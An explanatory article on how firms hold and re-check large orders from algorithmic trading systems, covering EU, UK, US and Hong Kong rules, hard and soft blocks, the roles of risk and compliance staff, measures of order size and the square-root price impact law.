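# Second verification of large trades made by automated trading systems

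## Automated trading and the second check on large orders

In automated, or algorithmic, trading, a computer program decides at least one part of an order: whether to place it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it once it is in the market. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading still counts as algorithmic if a program chose the price or size, even when a trader must approve every order before it goes out. ESMA also notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

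Most orders from automated trading systems reach the market without anyone looking at them. Automatic tests screen every order and hold a few, often because they are unusually large, until a person has looked at them. Second verification is a check of an order, before or soon after its release, by someone other than the person or system that originated it. In 2024, EU supervisors examined firms' automatic tests to follow up on the Nordic flash crash of 2022, a sudden fall in share prices that began with a mistaken order at Citigroup.

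The European Commission's detailed rules on algorithmic trading are set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6 and the UK has kept in its own law. The regulation distinguishes between two kinds of algorithm. An investment decision algorithm picks the instrument to buy or sell. An order execution algorithm works out how to carry out a decision already taken, for instance by spreading a purchase evenly over an afternoon. A checker can compare an execution algorithm's order with the instruction behind it. A decision algorithm's order has no such instruction, so the checker has to compare it with the algorithm's mandate, the written statement of what it may trade, for what purpose and within what limits.

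### The path of an order

Suppose a firm in London runs a program that reads market prices and signals a purchase of 400,000 shares at £5 each. The first place to stop the trade is at the signal, because if the price feed has frozen, the program is using stale prices. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a trade association for the futures markets, recommends testing the incoming data, for example by checking the time since the last update or the distance from an average price. A failed test should raise an alert and block any resulting orders while someone investigates.

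The signal then becomes a parent order, which is the whole quantity to be traded. Its notional value, the quantity multiplied by the price, is £2 million. If the stock's average daily volume (ADV) is about 4 million shares, the order is a tenth of a day's trading. This is the best moment for a human checker to intervene, because the entire trade appears on one line and none of it has reached the market.

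Next, an execution algorithm divides the parent order into child orders, say 800 orders of 500 shares. Each goes through automatic tests, called pre-trade controls, before it reaches a trading venue. Price collars block an order priced too far from the market. Other limits cap an order's value, its size and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle switches off a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times, until a designated person switches it on again. Many of the ten trading firms in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) ran their tests on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's gateway.

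A firm that trades through a broker is also subject to the broker's limits, and the exchange applies its own limits to everyone. These limits overlap deliberately. FIA explains that a maximum order size keeps the trader within their own risk tolerance, keeps the broker's customer within the broker's limits, and protects price formation on the exchange. Exchanges can also reject or hold orders outside a price band, or pause the whole market for a few seconds or minutes.

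A person can still cancel child orders that are waiting unfilled at the venue. Kill functionality cancels all or some of them at once, though FIA regards it as a last resort, and it doesn't affect shares the firm has already bought. The venue reports each trade back through a feed that the firm compares with its own records, and a mismatch can expose a malfunction while the rest of the parent order is still trading. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, usually follows one or two business days later. After execution, the firm can sell the shares again at whatever price it can get, or ask the venue to cancel the trade. Cancellation rules differ between venues. In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), bank and market supervisors from ten countries and the EU urge senior managers to understand these differences before they need to request a cancellation.

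### Blocks, overrides and held orders

A hard block is a limit that stops an order and that the trader cannot override. A soft block is a lower limit that triggers a warning, which the trader may override. An override is a decision to let an order proceed although a control has flagged it. ESMA recommends that overriding take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. A held order is one that a control has stopped until a person releases, changes or rejects it.

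Suppose the London firm sets a soft block on parent orders at £5 million and a hard block at £15 million, and adds its own policy of holding any order above £10 million until a second person checks it.

| Shares entered | Notional value at £5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | £2 million | The order proceeds |
| 1,200,000 | £6 million | A soft block warns the trader, who may override it |
| 2,400,000 | £12 million | The order waits until a second person releases, changes or rejects it |
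| 4,000,000 | £20 million | A hard block stops the order |

The £20 million order is the original order with an extra zero. If the firm had applied its limits only to child orders, the mistake would have gone through. The algorithm would have sent 8,000 orders instead of 800, each for 500 shares worth an unremarkable £2,500. ESMA expects firms to limit parent orders as well as child orders, and to keep a running total of the child orders in case a faulty execution algorithm loops and buys more than the parent order specified.

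ESMA does not consider a block hard if the trader or the trading desk can lift it, whatever the firm calls it. It also says traders must not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones.

### Verifying, authorising, monitoring and reviewing

The European Commission allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. Verification and authorisation are separate acts, although people in firms often refer to them together as "sign-off".

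Verifying an order means confirming facts about it, such as that the client asked for 400,000 shares, that the price is in pounds rather than pence, and that the account is the right one. Authorising it means deciding that the firm will send it and taking responsibility for that decision. Even if a risk analyst confirms that a £20 million order is exactly what the fund manager wanted, the person with authority may refuse it because the market is too thin that day. A senior manager may also authorise an order whose quantity nobody has checked, but that approval provides no evidence that the quantity is correct.

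Real-time monitoring starts when the order is live and means watching orders and executions as they happen in order to intervene. Under the European Commission's rules, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function do this. They can cancel orders or shut the algorithm down, which limits the damage but does not undo trades already made. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

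Review takes place after trading and relies on records. Surveillance systems search past orders and trades for signs of market manipulation and produce alerts by the following trading day. A reviewer can find a pattern spread over hundreds of orders that would each have looked harmless to someone verifying them individually, but only after the orders have affected the market.

### The two-person principle

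Second verification is based on the two-person principle, which is older than automated trading and is also known as "four eyes" or "maker and checker". Under this principle, the person who creates a transaction cannot also approve it. A mistake then goes through only if both people miss it, and a fraudster needs an accomplice or a checker who can be fooled. The Senior Supervisors Group applies the same reasoning to software when it asks managers to consider the risks of letting traders develop their own algorithms, or letting developers test their own code and put it into production.

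A trader who runs an algorithm has often chosen its settings, so his review of its order is hardly a second check. He is easily mistaken for the checker because the algorithm does part of the maker's job. FMSB's *Front Office Supervision of Wholesale Traded Markets*, good-practice guidance from a standards body for wholesale markets, classes supervisors' review of activity they directed or influenced as self-supervision. It accepts a trading supervisor signing off the desk's profit-and-loss reports, which is established practice, but not signing off a breach of his own mandate.

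ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders for monitoring, nor does it regard an IT department as equipped to challenge them. A colleague on the same desk who checks an order may well spot an extra zero, but is badly placed to stop a trade that their boss wants.

### Desk, risk, compliance, audit and "head office"

Large firms divide the work among four groups. The trading desk runs the algorithms, places the orders and monitors them. Risk management, which is independent of the desk, sets and monitors limits on losses and exposure. In the EU and the UK, risk management, not compliance, verifies a blocked order before it is released. The Senior Supervisors Group would also let risk managers delay or decline business that looks too large for the firm, until senior management has considered it.

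The compliance function checks that trading follows the law and the firm's policies. It helps set the limits, receives reports of suspicious trading and decides what to do about them, which may include reporting to the regulator. Each year the risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms and controls, and internal audit examines it. The general EU rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) also treat the three functions separately, with an article on each.

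A policy that sends large trades to "head office" for approval does not specify which of these groups it means or where they are. Head office is often a group risk or compliance function in a different legal entity from the one that places the order, possibly in another country. Its staff may also be asleep when an order needs approval, since it is usually 3 a.m. in New York when the London market opens at 8 a.m.

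FMSB accepts supervision from another location if the firm clearly divides responsibilities between remote and local supervisors and names delegates for absences. It thinks remote supervision may even be preferable when the relevant experience is at the other location. The firm is still legally responsible, however. When a firm hands its risk management to another company in the same group, ESMA expects a designated function inside the firm to help set its pre-trade limits. UK practice seems consistent with this, as the FCA found that many firms developed and deployed their algorithms globally but had them approved locally.

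### Why people check so few orders

High-speed programs trade in milliseconds or microseconds. Even a much slower program, sending 100 orders a second, would send another 3,000 while a careful person spent half a minute reading one. An alert that arrives within the permitted five seconds may still come 500 orders late. The Senior Supervisors Group was concerned about the exposure that can build up this way during the day, before the end-of-day risk checks begin. One of its examples is Knight Capital, a US broker whose order-routing system malfunctioned in 2012.

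People check orders that a control has flagged, parent orders instead of child orders, and baskets (lists of orders in many securities that a trader submits together), because these arrive in manageable numbers. They also check changes to the limits, which deserve more care than any single order because a limit raised by mistake lets through every later order beneath it. ESMA wants both risk management and compliance involved whenever a firm revises the settings of a hard block. People can also check an algorithm before it trades in volume. Firms in the FCA's review sent small pilot trades into the live market and scrutinised the results.

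### Errors and unsanctioned trading

The second check is meant to catch both errors and unsanctioned trading, which call for different evidence. To catch an error, where the order differs from what somebody meant, the checker needs the original instruction, the current market price, the currency and unit, and a measure of normal size for that stock, such as its average daily volume. The checker should get the instruction from the client or the fund manager, not from the order ticket, which will repeat the mistake.

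An unauthorised order may be exactly what its maker intended, even though the firm never permitted it. Comparing the order with the instruction proves little if the person who gave the instruction is the problem, and a decision algorithm may have had no instruction to compare. A purchase of 400,000 shares at £5 can match its paperwork exactly and still come from an algorithm that the firm approved only for government bonds. The checker therefore needs to see the mandate and know who may operate the algorithm, and in which markets. The better inventories that the FCA saw recorded all of this, along with each algorithm's intended behaviour. The checker also needs the trading history, because FMSB's indicators of unauthorised trading include cancelled and corrected trades, trading at unusual hours and breaches of the rule that staff take time away from the desk, none of which appears on an order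 ticket.

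## What regulators require and what compliance staff do

Article 15(6) of RTS 6 is the closest legal rule to second verification. It requires risk management to verify a blocked order and a designated individual to authorise its release. The European Commission lets firms release blocked orders this way only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The regulation gives compliance staff several other duties but no set part in the release.

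### Releasing a blocked order

Suppose the London firm's £15 million hard block has stopped the £20 million order, but the order is correct and the fund manager does want 4 million shares. A risk manager checks the order, the designated individual agrees to send it, and the firm makes an exception for this one trade. The limit stays at £15 million, so it would also stop another £20 million order that afternoon. If the firm releases orders like this every day, they are hardly exceptional, and its limit is probably wrong.

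Article 15(6) covers any order that the firm's pre-trade controls have blocked. One of those controls must block orders from a trader who lacks permission to trade the instrument. In that case, the risk manager needs to know why the trader lacks permission and who could grant it, so confirming the quantity with the client would not help.

The European Commission leaves most of the detail to firms. It does not list the facts that risk management must verify, set a deadline, describe the record that the firm should keep or specify how senior the designated individual must be. It is a little more specific about new software, as Article 5 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm.

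A firm could therefore choose its chief risk officer or head of compliance to authorise blocked orders. The head of the trading desk would be a doubtful choice. Article 1 requires firms to separate the tasks of trading desks from those of supporting functions, including risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

Article 15(6) is also unclear about what risk management must verify. Read literally, it requires verification of the firm's "procedures and arrangements", not of the order itself, so a firm might argue that risk management need only approve the written procedure once. That reading fits badly with the article's preceding sentence, which limits the procedures to a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. Someone approving a procedure months earlier could not know what would make a later trade exceptional. A firm is therefore safer if its risk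 managers review each blocked order.

Firms cannot avoid these rules by having a person approve every order, since ESMA still counts such trading as algorithmic. However, the European Commission's testing requirements do not apply to algorithms that only make investment decisions, if people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means.

Firms that trade both with and without algorithms need to apply Article 15 only to their algorithmic trading. ESMA still expects them to have controls, such as price collars or maximum order values, to stop mistaken orders in their other trading, because general EU risk management rules apply to all of a firm's business.

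### The duties of compliance staff

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know them in technical detail. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able to reach whoever can use it at all times. If the firm outsources compliance, it must give the outside provider the same information it would give its own staff.

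Under Article 3, the European Commission requires firms to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people responsible for algorithmic trading when that trading causes disorderly conditions or looks like market abuse. Firms must also tell compliance staff about changes to how their trading systems function. Risk management must tell compliance about any deficiencies it finds during its annual validation.

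Compliance's most specific duty is in Article 13(8), which covers how it handles reports of suspicious trading. Surveillance staff must report possible breaches of the law or the firm's own policies to compliance, which may then alert the trading venue or send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report.

This duty gives a firm's internal policy some legal weight. No regulator requires the London firm to hold orders above £10 million for a second person to check. But once the firm has adopted that policy, surveillance staff who notice a trader splitting a £12 million order in two to avoid the check have to report it to compliance.

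Suspicious transaction and order reports mostly concern insider dealing, which is trading on confidential information. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK regulator's plans, states that insider dealing accounted for 82% of the 3,806 reports in 2025. A check for unusual size would miss much of this misconduct, since an insider can place an order of ordinary size with correct paperwork.

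Article 16(2) assigns real-time monitoring to the trader and an independent risk function, not to compliance. The European Commission lets the independent monitor work for an outside company, as long as the monitor does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and firms must test their contact procedures for emergencies outside trading hours.

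Article 15(6) does not require cover for when the person who authorises blocked orders is absent, so each firm has to make its own arrangements.

### ESMA's view of hard and soft blocks

ESMA's briefing of 26 February 2026 is the most detailed official account of how these limits should work. It is not binding, and firms do not have to explain departures from it. But ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, so a firm that ignores it may still have to defend its choices.

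ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory because Article 15 obliges firms to stop orders that breach preset limits. It strongly recommends soft blocks but does not consider them mandatory. A soft block should warn the monitoring staff as well as the trader, and repeated warnings should prompt those staff to look for unusual activity. If a firm lets traders set their own soft blocks, ESMA expects it to train them to do so.

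Trading, risk management and compliance should set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know the market and the needs of the business, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. By helping to set a single limit, compliance can affect thousands of orders without approving any of them. For soft blocks, ESMA says only that compliance should ideally be involved.

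### Overriding a hard block

ESMA's guidance on overrides is hard to reconcile with Article 15(6). In paragraph 73 of the briefing, ESMA says traders should not override a hard block on their own, or even with a third party's consent, without a thorough review of the parameters behind it. The European Commission requires no such review before a firm releases a blocked order. But in paragraph 97, ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for such releases, so it evidently did not mean to abolish the exception.

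The two paragraphs probably concern different decisions. Paragraph 73 covers a trader who wants to get past a limit, perhaps with a colleague's agreement, while Article 15(6) covers a decision by the firm that involves both risk management and a designated individual. On this reading, a trader can ask for an exception but cannot grant one.

Whether ESMA's briefing adds a step to the European Commission's procedure depends on what ESMA means by a "third party", which it does not define. If the term includes the firm's own risk managers, a trader who had their consent would still need a review of the parameters. If it means an outsider, or a colleague with no formal role in the release, the procedure is unchanged. In a direct conflict, the Commission's regulation would prevail because the briefing isn't law.

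The London firm could satisfy both texts if the risk manager, while verifying the £20 million order, also considered whether £15 million is still a sensible limit for that stock and recorded the answer. If so, the firm keeps the limit and releases the order as an exception. Otherwise, the firm changes the limit, and ESMA expects compliance to be involved in that change alongside risk management. However, a thorough review may delay the order too long.

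Changing a limit to let one order through would usually be the worse option, because the change remains in place after the order. ESMA also lists altered thresholds among the changes after which retesting would be good practice.

ESMA also suggests writing hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible, so that nobody can introduce an order above the limit. This protects well against errors such as an extra zero, but makes an exception under Article 15(6) harder to carry out. The firm would need another controlled way to send the order, such as manual entry by an authorised person, with its own limits and record of approvals.

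### The UK version

Article 15(6) has the same wording in the UK's version of RTS 6. As of June 2026, the UK text of Articles 13, 15 and 16 had not changed since 1 January 2021. The only later change in that chapter was to Article 9, on the annual self-assessment, in October 2025.

The last paragraph of Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation, as it now applies in the UK, covers firms that have no risk management function. At such a firm, the duties of risk management pass to "any other function" that the firm has established with regard to the UK's general rules on risk control. This applies to the whole regulation, so those duties include verifying blocked orders. The text does not exclude compliance from this role, so a compliance officer at a small firm might verify an order because nobody else is available. The officer would be standing in for risk management, and the firm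 would still need a designated individual to authorise the order.

UK regulators are rewriting other parts of the rules they inherited from the EU. Comments on the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) are due by 16 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the proposals would move provisions from RTS 7, which governs trading venues' systems, into the FCA's Market Conduct sourcebook and revoke RTS 8 entirely. The law firm's list of changes does not include RTS 6. CMS reports only that the FCA will continue to monitor firms' use of algorithms.

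UK banks that trade algorithmically also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms. The PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018), known as SS5/18, sets out what the PRA expects of them. SS5/18 applies even to products outside the regulated markets, such as spot foreign exchange, the ordinary buying and selling of currencies.

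The PRA concentrates on approving algorithms and controlling limits. Before a bank uses an algorithm, every relevant function has to consider and sign off the risks that concern it. The bank also has to keep an inventory of its risk controls. For each control, the inventory should show the current setting, any other values that staff can choose without authorisation, and who has authority to change the setting.

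Some of these controls are in the trading desk's own computer systems, which risk management may be unable to access directly. In that case, the PRA expects a policy that identifies who may change the controls on risk management's instructions. Without one, a desk could raise its own limits instead of requesting an exception.

The PRA also expects procedures for escalating breaches of limits, but does not specify who should release a single blocked order. Article 15(6) covers that. Compliance must ensure that the bank's algorithmic trading as a whole follows the PRA's rules and expectations.

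### The United States and Hong Kong

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 and which brokers call the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, and covers their customers' orders as well as their own, whether or not an algorithm produced them. These firms' controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside suitable price or size limits, or look like duplicates.

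With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. ESMA similarly holds that when an EU firm lets clients trade through its systems, only that firm may set or change the limits. The SEC also requires the broker's chief executive, or an equivalent officer, to certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC has no equivalent of Article 15(6). It leaves brokers to decide, in their written supervisory procedures, how to handle a rejected order that the customer insists is correct. It requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after trades are executed, but this gives them no power to approve the trades beforehand.

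FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, added guidance on algorithms in *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015). The notice recommends good communication between compliance staff and the people who develop trading strategies, similar to what Article 2 of RTS 6 requires. It does not recommend that compliance staff approve individual trades.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission covers electronic trading in paragraph 18 and Schedule 7 of its code of conduct. Each firm must make at least one senior officer responsible for the overall management and supervision of its electronic trading system. The trading, risk and compliance functions all contribute to the system's governance. As in the US, the firm decides who may release a particular order.

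| Rules | Who verifies a blocked order | Who authorises its release | Must compliance approve single trades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, RTS 6 | Risk management | A designated individual | No |
| UK, RTS 6 | Risk management, or another function if the firm has none | A designated individual | No |
| UK banks, PRA statement | Not specified; RTS 6 applies | Not specified; RTS 6 applies | No |
| US, Rule 15c3-5 and FINRA guidance | The broker decides | The broker decides | No |
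| Hong Kong, code of conduct | The firm decides | The firm decides | No |

A firm in any of these places may still choose to require compliance approval. But a policy that cites RTS 6 or Rule 15c3-5 as the reason would be wrong, and could mislead staff about who has to act if the compliance officer is away. In the EU and the UK, it could also lead the firm to breach Article 15(6) by sending blocked orders to compliance instead of risk management.

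### How UK firms apply the rules

The FCA's 2025 review covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings on the areas it wanted to examine further. It concluded that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, which in most cases they had adjusted to the type of algorithm and the asset class.

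The FCA found that some compliance staff had little oversight of those controls and understood them poorly. At some firms, they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded, and a few firms left compliance training out of their self-assessments. At other firms, compliance staff knew the technology very well, and before the firm deployed an algorithm, they questioned its developers closely about how it would behave.

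Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the controls. When a control blocks an order at one of these firms, staff may not know who can explain why the limit is there or whether it is still appropriate.

The FCA did not report how many firms had each weakness, how many blocked orders the firms had released, or who had released them. Its finding that the limits were adequate is therefore reassuring about the automatic part of the system, but does not show how well people handled the exceptions.

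*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an earlier academic study from Southampton, gives more detail about what compliance staff can and cannot do. The researcher interviewed 19 practitioners in the spring and summer of 2021. Thirteen held senior roles at investment firms, in areas such as compliance, risk and trading. The others were three regulators, two experts in trade surveillance and a consultant on algorithmic trading. The firms included five brokers serving mainly wholesale clients, a retail broker, a market maker and a hedge fund.

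One senior compliance professional doubted that his firm met the requirement for a general understanding of its algorithms. He thought very few people outside the trading desk and the development team could explain in basic terms what each algorithm did. Several firms had kept registers of their algorithms to help, but readers needed some technical knowledge to understand the registers.

Another compliance professional worried that his colleagues depended on what the programmers told them, and so could not provide an independent check. His remedy was to recruit former traders and programmers, who would recognize an implausible explanation. People outside compliance described the problem more bluntly, and one claimed that trading staff "would pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people". At smaller firms, compliance staff also had trouble finding time for algorithms alongside complaints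 and checks on advertising.

If the London firm sent its £12 million orders to a compliance officer in this position, the officer could check the quantity against the client's instruction. But they might have to ask the person who wrote the algorithm whether it should have produced the order at all, and their approval would then add little independent judgement.

The interviewees were also unconvinced by real-time monitoring. A surveillance specialist at a software company preferred to examine trades the next day, when he could see how the price had moved before and after. An experienced surveillance officer said that watching trades live would fundamentally change what compliance does, and that he would hand the job back to the business. These views are broadly consistent with Article 16, which assigns live monitoring to traders and risk staff, but they suggest that some compliance teams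 are poorly prepared to decide on orders while the market is moving.

One participant said that his firm had no kill switch as such because it did not trade on its own account. This explanation was wrong, because Article 12 of the European Commission's rules requires firms to be able to cancel their clients' unexecuted orders as well as their own. The firm was not necessarily breaking the rule, since it may have had another way to cancel orders.

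These interviews show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common they are. The researcher found participants through his own professional network, some people declined to take part because of confidentiality, and the interviews took place five years ago. Even so, the FCA later found the same gaps in compliance staff's knowledge using different evidence and a different group of firms, so the gaps were probably not limited to the people interviewed.

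The interviewees said little about the pre-trade limits themselves. The study offers several possible reasons, including that firms were already used to managing market and credit risk, and that they had set the limits so loosely that they rarely constrained trading. The researcher could not tell which was right. Loose limits would be a serious weakness, because an order that passes every limit never reaches the risk manager or the designated individual, however carefully the firm has written its procedure for releasing orders.

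## Choosing which orders to hold for review

Merrill Lynch, a US broker, set a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for three months' worth of trading would have passed. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), mistaken orders got through the firm's limits and disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some other limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. The firm paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

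A limit can also be so tight that the firm holds thousands of ordinary orders. Its reviewers will then be slow to reach the few that are wrong, and the delays will cost money. The firm needs to pick out the orders most likely to do harm, and no single measure of "large" does this.

### Six measures of size

Notional value is the natural starting point because it puts every order in the same unit and the firm can compare it with its capital. But a fixed money limit misses mistakes on small orders. An extra zero turns a £2 million order into a £20 million one, which the London firm's hard block stops. The same mistake turns an £800,000 order into an £8 million one, which is below the firm's £10 million threshold for holding orders, so the trader sees only a warning that he can override.

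A money limit works even less well when it covers many instruments. *Maximum Order Value*, a notice from the German derivatives exchange Eurex, describes a check with a single limit in euros for each user. The user has to set it high enough for the largest order they would legitimately place in any contract, so it is too loose for all the other contracts. Orders that arrive by computer can also carry a "skip flag" that turns the check off, an option Eurex does not offer for orders typed into its own screens.

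A limit on share quantity doesn't depend on the price, so it still works when the price is wrong. If a program reads £5 as 5 pence, an order for 4 million shares appears to be worth £200,000 and passes any sensible money limit. FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of the messaging standard that many firms use to send orders, has separate codes for price, value and quantity checks. Quantity limits have to differ from stock to stock, though, because an order for 400,000 shares is worth £2 million at £5 a share and £200 million at £500.

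Stating an order's size as a percentage of average daily volume (ADV) compares it with how much of the stock usually trades in a day. By this measure, Merrill's limit was 63 times a normal day's trading. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) treats a fixed limit for each client or strategy as a basic control. It rates limits more highly if they adjust to the stock's ADV and to the quantity available at the best current price.

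Such a limit can still let through a very expensive order in a heavily traded stock. It also doesn't account for how quickly an order is executed. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes a client who wanted Merrill to buy 200,000 shares of Tyco International over the course of the day. A trader entered the right quantity but mistakenly sent the order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds.

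Whether to hold an order also depends on how much time is left to trade it. An order for 12% of average daily volume (ADV) is large but not unreasonable if the firm has all day to trade it. According to the US exchanges' findings, published by Markets Media, Merrill was selling Anadarko Petroleum shares in an order of about that size near the end of the day. The trader feared that part of it was stuck, so he entered another order for 150,000 shares and told the algorithm to trade aggressively. By the time both orders had traded, the price had fallen from $90.24 to one cent.

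The total value of a basket reveals errors that no single line would show. If a trader submits 200 orders of £400,000 each, every line looks ordinary but the total is £80 million. Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 was a basket. The firm should add up purchases and sales separately, because a basket that buys £40 million of shares and sells £40 million has a net value of zero, even if someone has reversed every instruction. A reasonable total can also hide one line that amounts to most of a day's trading in a small company.

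A limit on the total value of orders over a period catches repeated orders, including those a trader has split to stay below a per-order limit. The FCA's 2018 examples of stronger controls include limits on exposure within a 15-minute window. However, an algorithm can stay just under the limit in every window and still build a large position. If the limit is £10 million, a program that buys £9 million of shares in each of the 34 windows in a London trading day ends up with £306 million of shares.

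Orders can be held for review based on the resulting position, meaning what the firm will own or owe after the trade. This would reveal a large position built up over several orders. It also helps a reviewer tell an order that adds risk from one that removes it. For example, selling £12 million of shares out of a £12 million holding leaves the firm with no stake in those shares. A position limit misses a program that repeatedly buys and sells the same shares at a loss, because its position stays near zero. The limit also depends on prompt and accurate records of earlier trades.

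### Parent orders, child orders and running totals

A firm can apply most of these measures to the parent order, each child order or the running total of the child orders. ESMA wants firms to check all three, so limits on child orders alone are not enough.

Each check catches a different fault. Suppose the London firm wants 400,000 shares. If the trader types 4 million, the parent check catches it. If the trader types the right number but the algorithm sends it as one child order instead of 800, the child order check has to stop it. If the algorithm sends correct child orders of 500 shares but loses count and starts again after the 800th, only the running total is wrong. A person can review the mistyped order before anything trades. But when the running total reaches its limit, the firm already owns 400,000 shares, so the control should stop the algorithm at once, before anyone investigates.

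### Estimating how far an order will move the price

A large purchase pushes the price up and a large sale pushes it down. The usual estimate of this effect, called price impact, is:

impact ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price movement, and Y is a constant, usually near 1, that researchers estimate from past trades. Under this formula, known as the square-root law, trading 1% of a day's volume moves the price by roughly a tenth of its daily volatility, much more than if impact rose in proportion to size. Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, tested the law on nearly 500,000 futures trades by their own firm, the investment manager Capital Fund Management. They measured impact as the average execution shortfall, the amount by which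 a trader's price is worse than the price when the order began.

The table assumes two stocks with daily volatility of 2% and Y equal to 1. The firm's cost is less than the order's value multiplied by the price move, because the early child orders trade before the price has moved far. If the price move grows with the square root of the quantity bought so far, the firm pays on average about two thirds of the full move.

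| Order | Value of a day's trading | Order as share of daily volume | Estimated price move | Estimated cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 billion | 1% | 0.2% | $67,000 |
| $2 million | $4 million | 50% | 1.4% | $19,000 |

A limit of $10 million would hold the first order and release the second, although the second would move its market seven times as far. A limit of 10% of average daily volume (ADV) would hold the second and release the first, although the first costs the firm more. The firm needs both limits because the money limit protects the firm, while the impact limit protects the stock's market.

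The formula can also produce a threshold. If the firm wants to review any order likely to move the price by at least 0.5%, it would hold orders above 6.25% of daily volume when volatility is 2%. When volatility doubles to 4%, the threshold falls to about 1.6%. A threshold fixed as a percentage of average daily volume would let through orders that are much more disruptive on volatile days.

### How far to trust the estimate

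The figure of 1.4% is an extrapolation. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied about 7.7 million institutional orders in US shares and found that the formula worked reasonably well between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Above 10%, impact seemed to level off or even fall. They suspected this was because investors buy more when the price drops and less when it rises, so the largest completed orders tend to be those that moved the price little. An order sent by mistake would not be selected in this way. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, also say the law normally holds up to about 10% of daily volume, and report that researchers still disagree about why it holds.

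The shape of the curve is well supported within that range. The square-root law predicts that impact rises with order size to the power of 0.5. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found an average exponent of 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data, using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. In US data, Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, found that a logarithmic curve fitted a much wider range of order sizes than the square root did. The square root fitted well only over a range where the largest orders were about a hundred times the smallest, the same width as the range Bucci and colleagues found.

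The constant Y is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's average was 0.84 when they calculated it by stock and 1.50 by trader. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, though it reconstructed the parent orders from anonymous data. These values put the estimated price move for the $50 million order between 0.07% and 0.3%. A firm with enough trading history would do better to estimate Y from its own orders.

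The formula contains no term for speed. Bouchaud and colleagues defend this omission, saying that an order has essentially the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of market volume while it trades. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) restricts the law to orders that trade neither too fast nor too slowly. The Tyco order, a day's buying released in an instant, was far too fast to meet that condition.

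Execution style may matter even at normal speeds. On Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, traders can announce an order publicly and have the system trade it at regular intervals. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, found that these announced orders moved the price about 0.09% less than comparable hidden ones. The typical order in that market was worth only about $9,000, so the result may not apply to large share orders.

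All of these estimates are averages over many orders. In Bucci and colleagues' data, the best version of the formula explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, because so much else moves prices. A reviewer can use the estimate to decide which of two orders to check first, but not to predict what will happen to either.

Bucci and colleagues also found that the market responds to the net total of everyone's orders, without distinguishing between them. If four of a firm's algorithms each buy 2% of a stock's daily volume, the formula predicts a price move of 0.28% for each order checked separately, but 0.57% for the combined 8%. The firm should therefore add up its algorithms' orders in a stock before applying the formula.

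### How many people the reviews need

Suppose a firm's algorithms receive or create 40,000 parent orders a day and the firm holds 0.5% of them, or 200, for review. At four minutes each, the reviews take about 13 hours. London's main trading session lasts eight and a half hours, so two people could just keep up if the orders arrived evenly and neither took a break.

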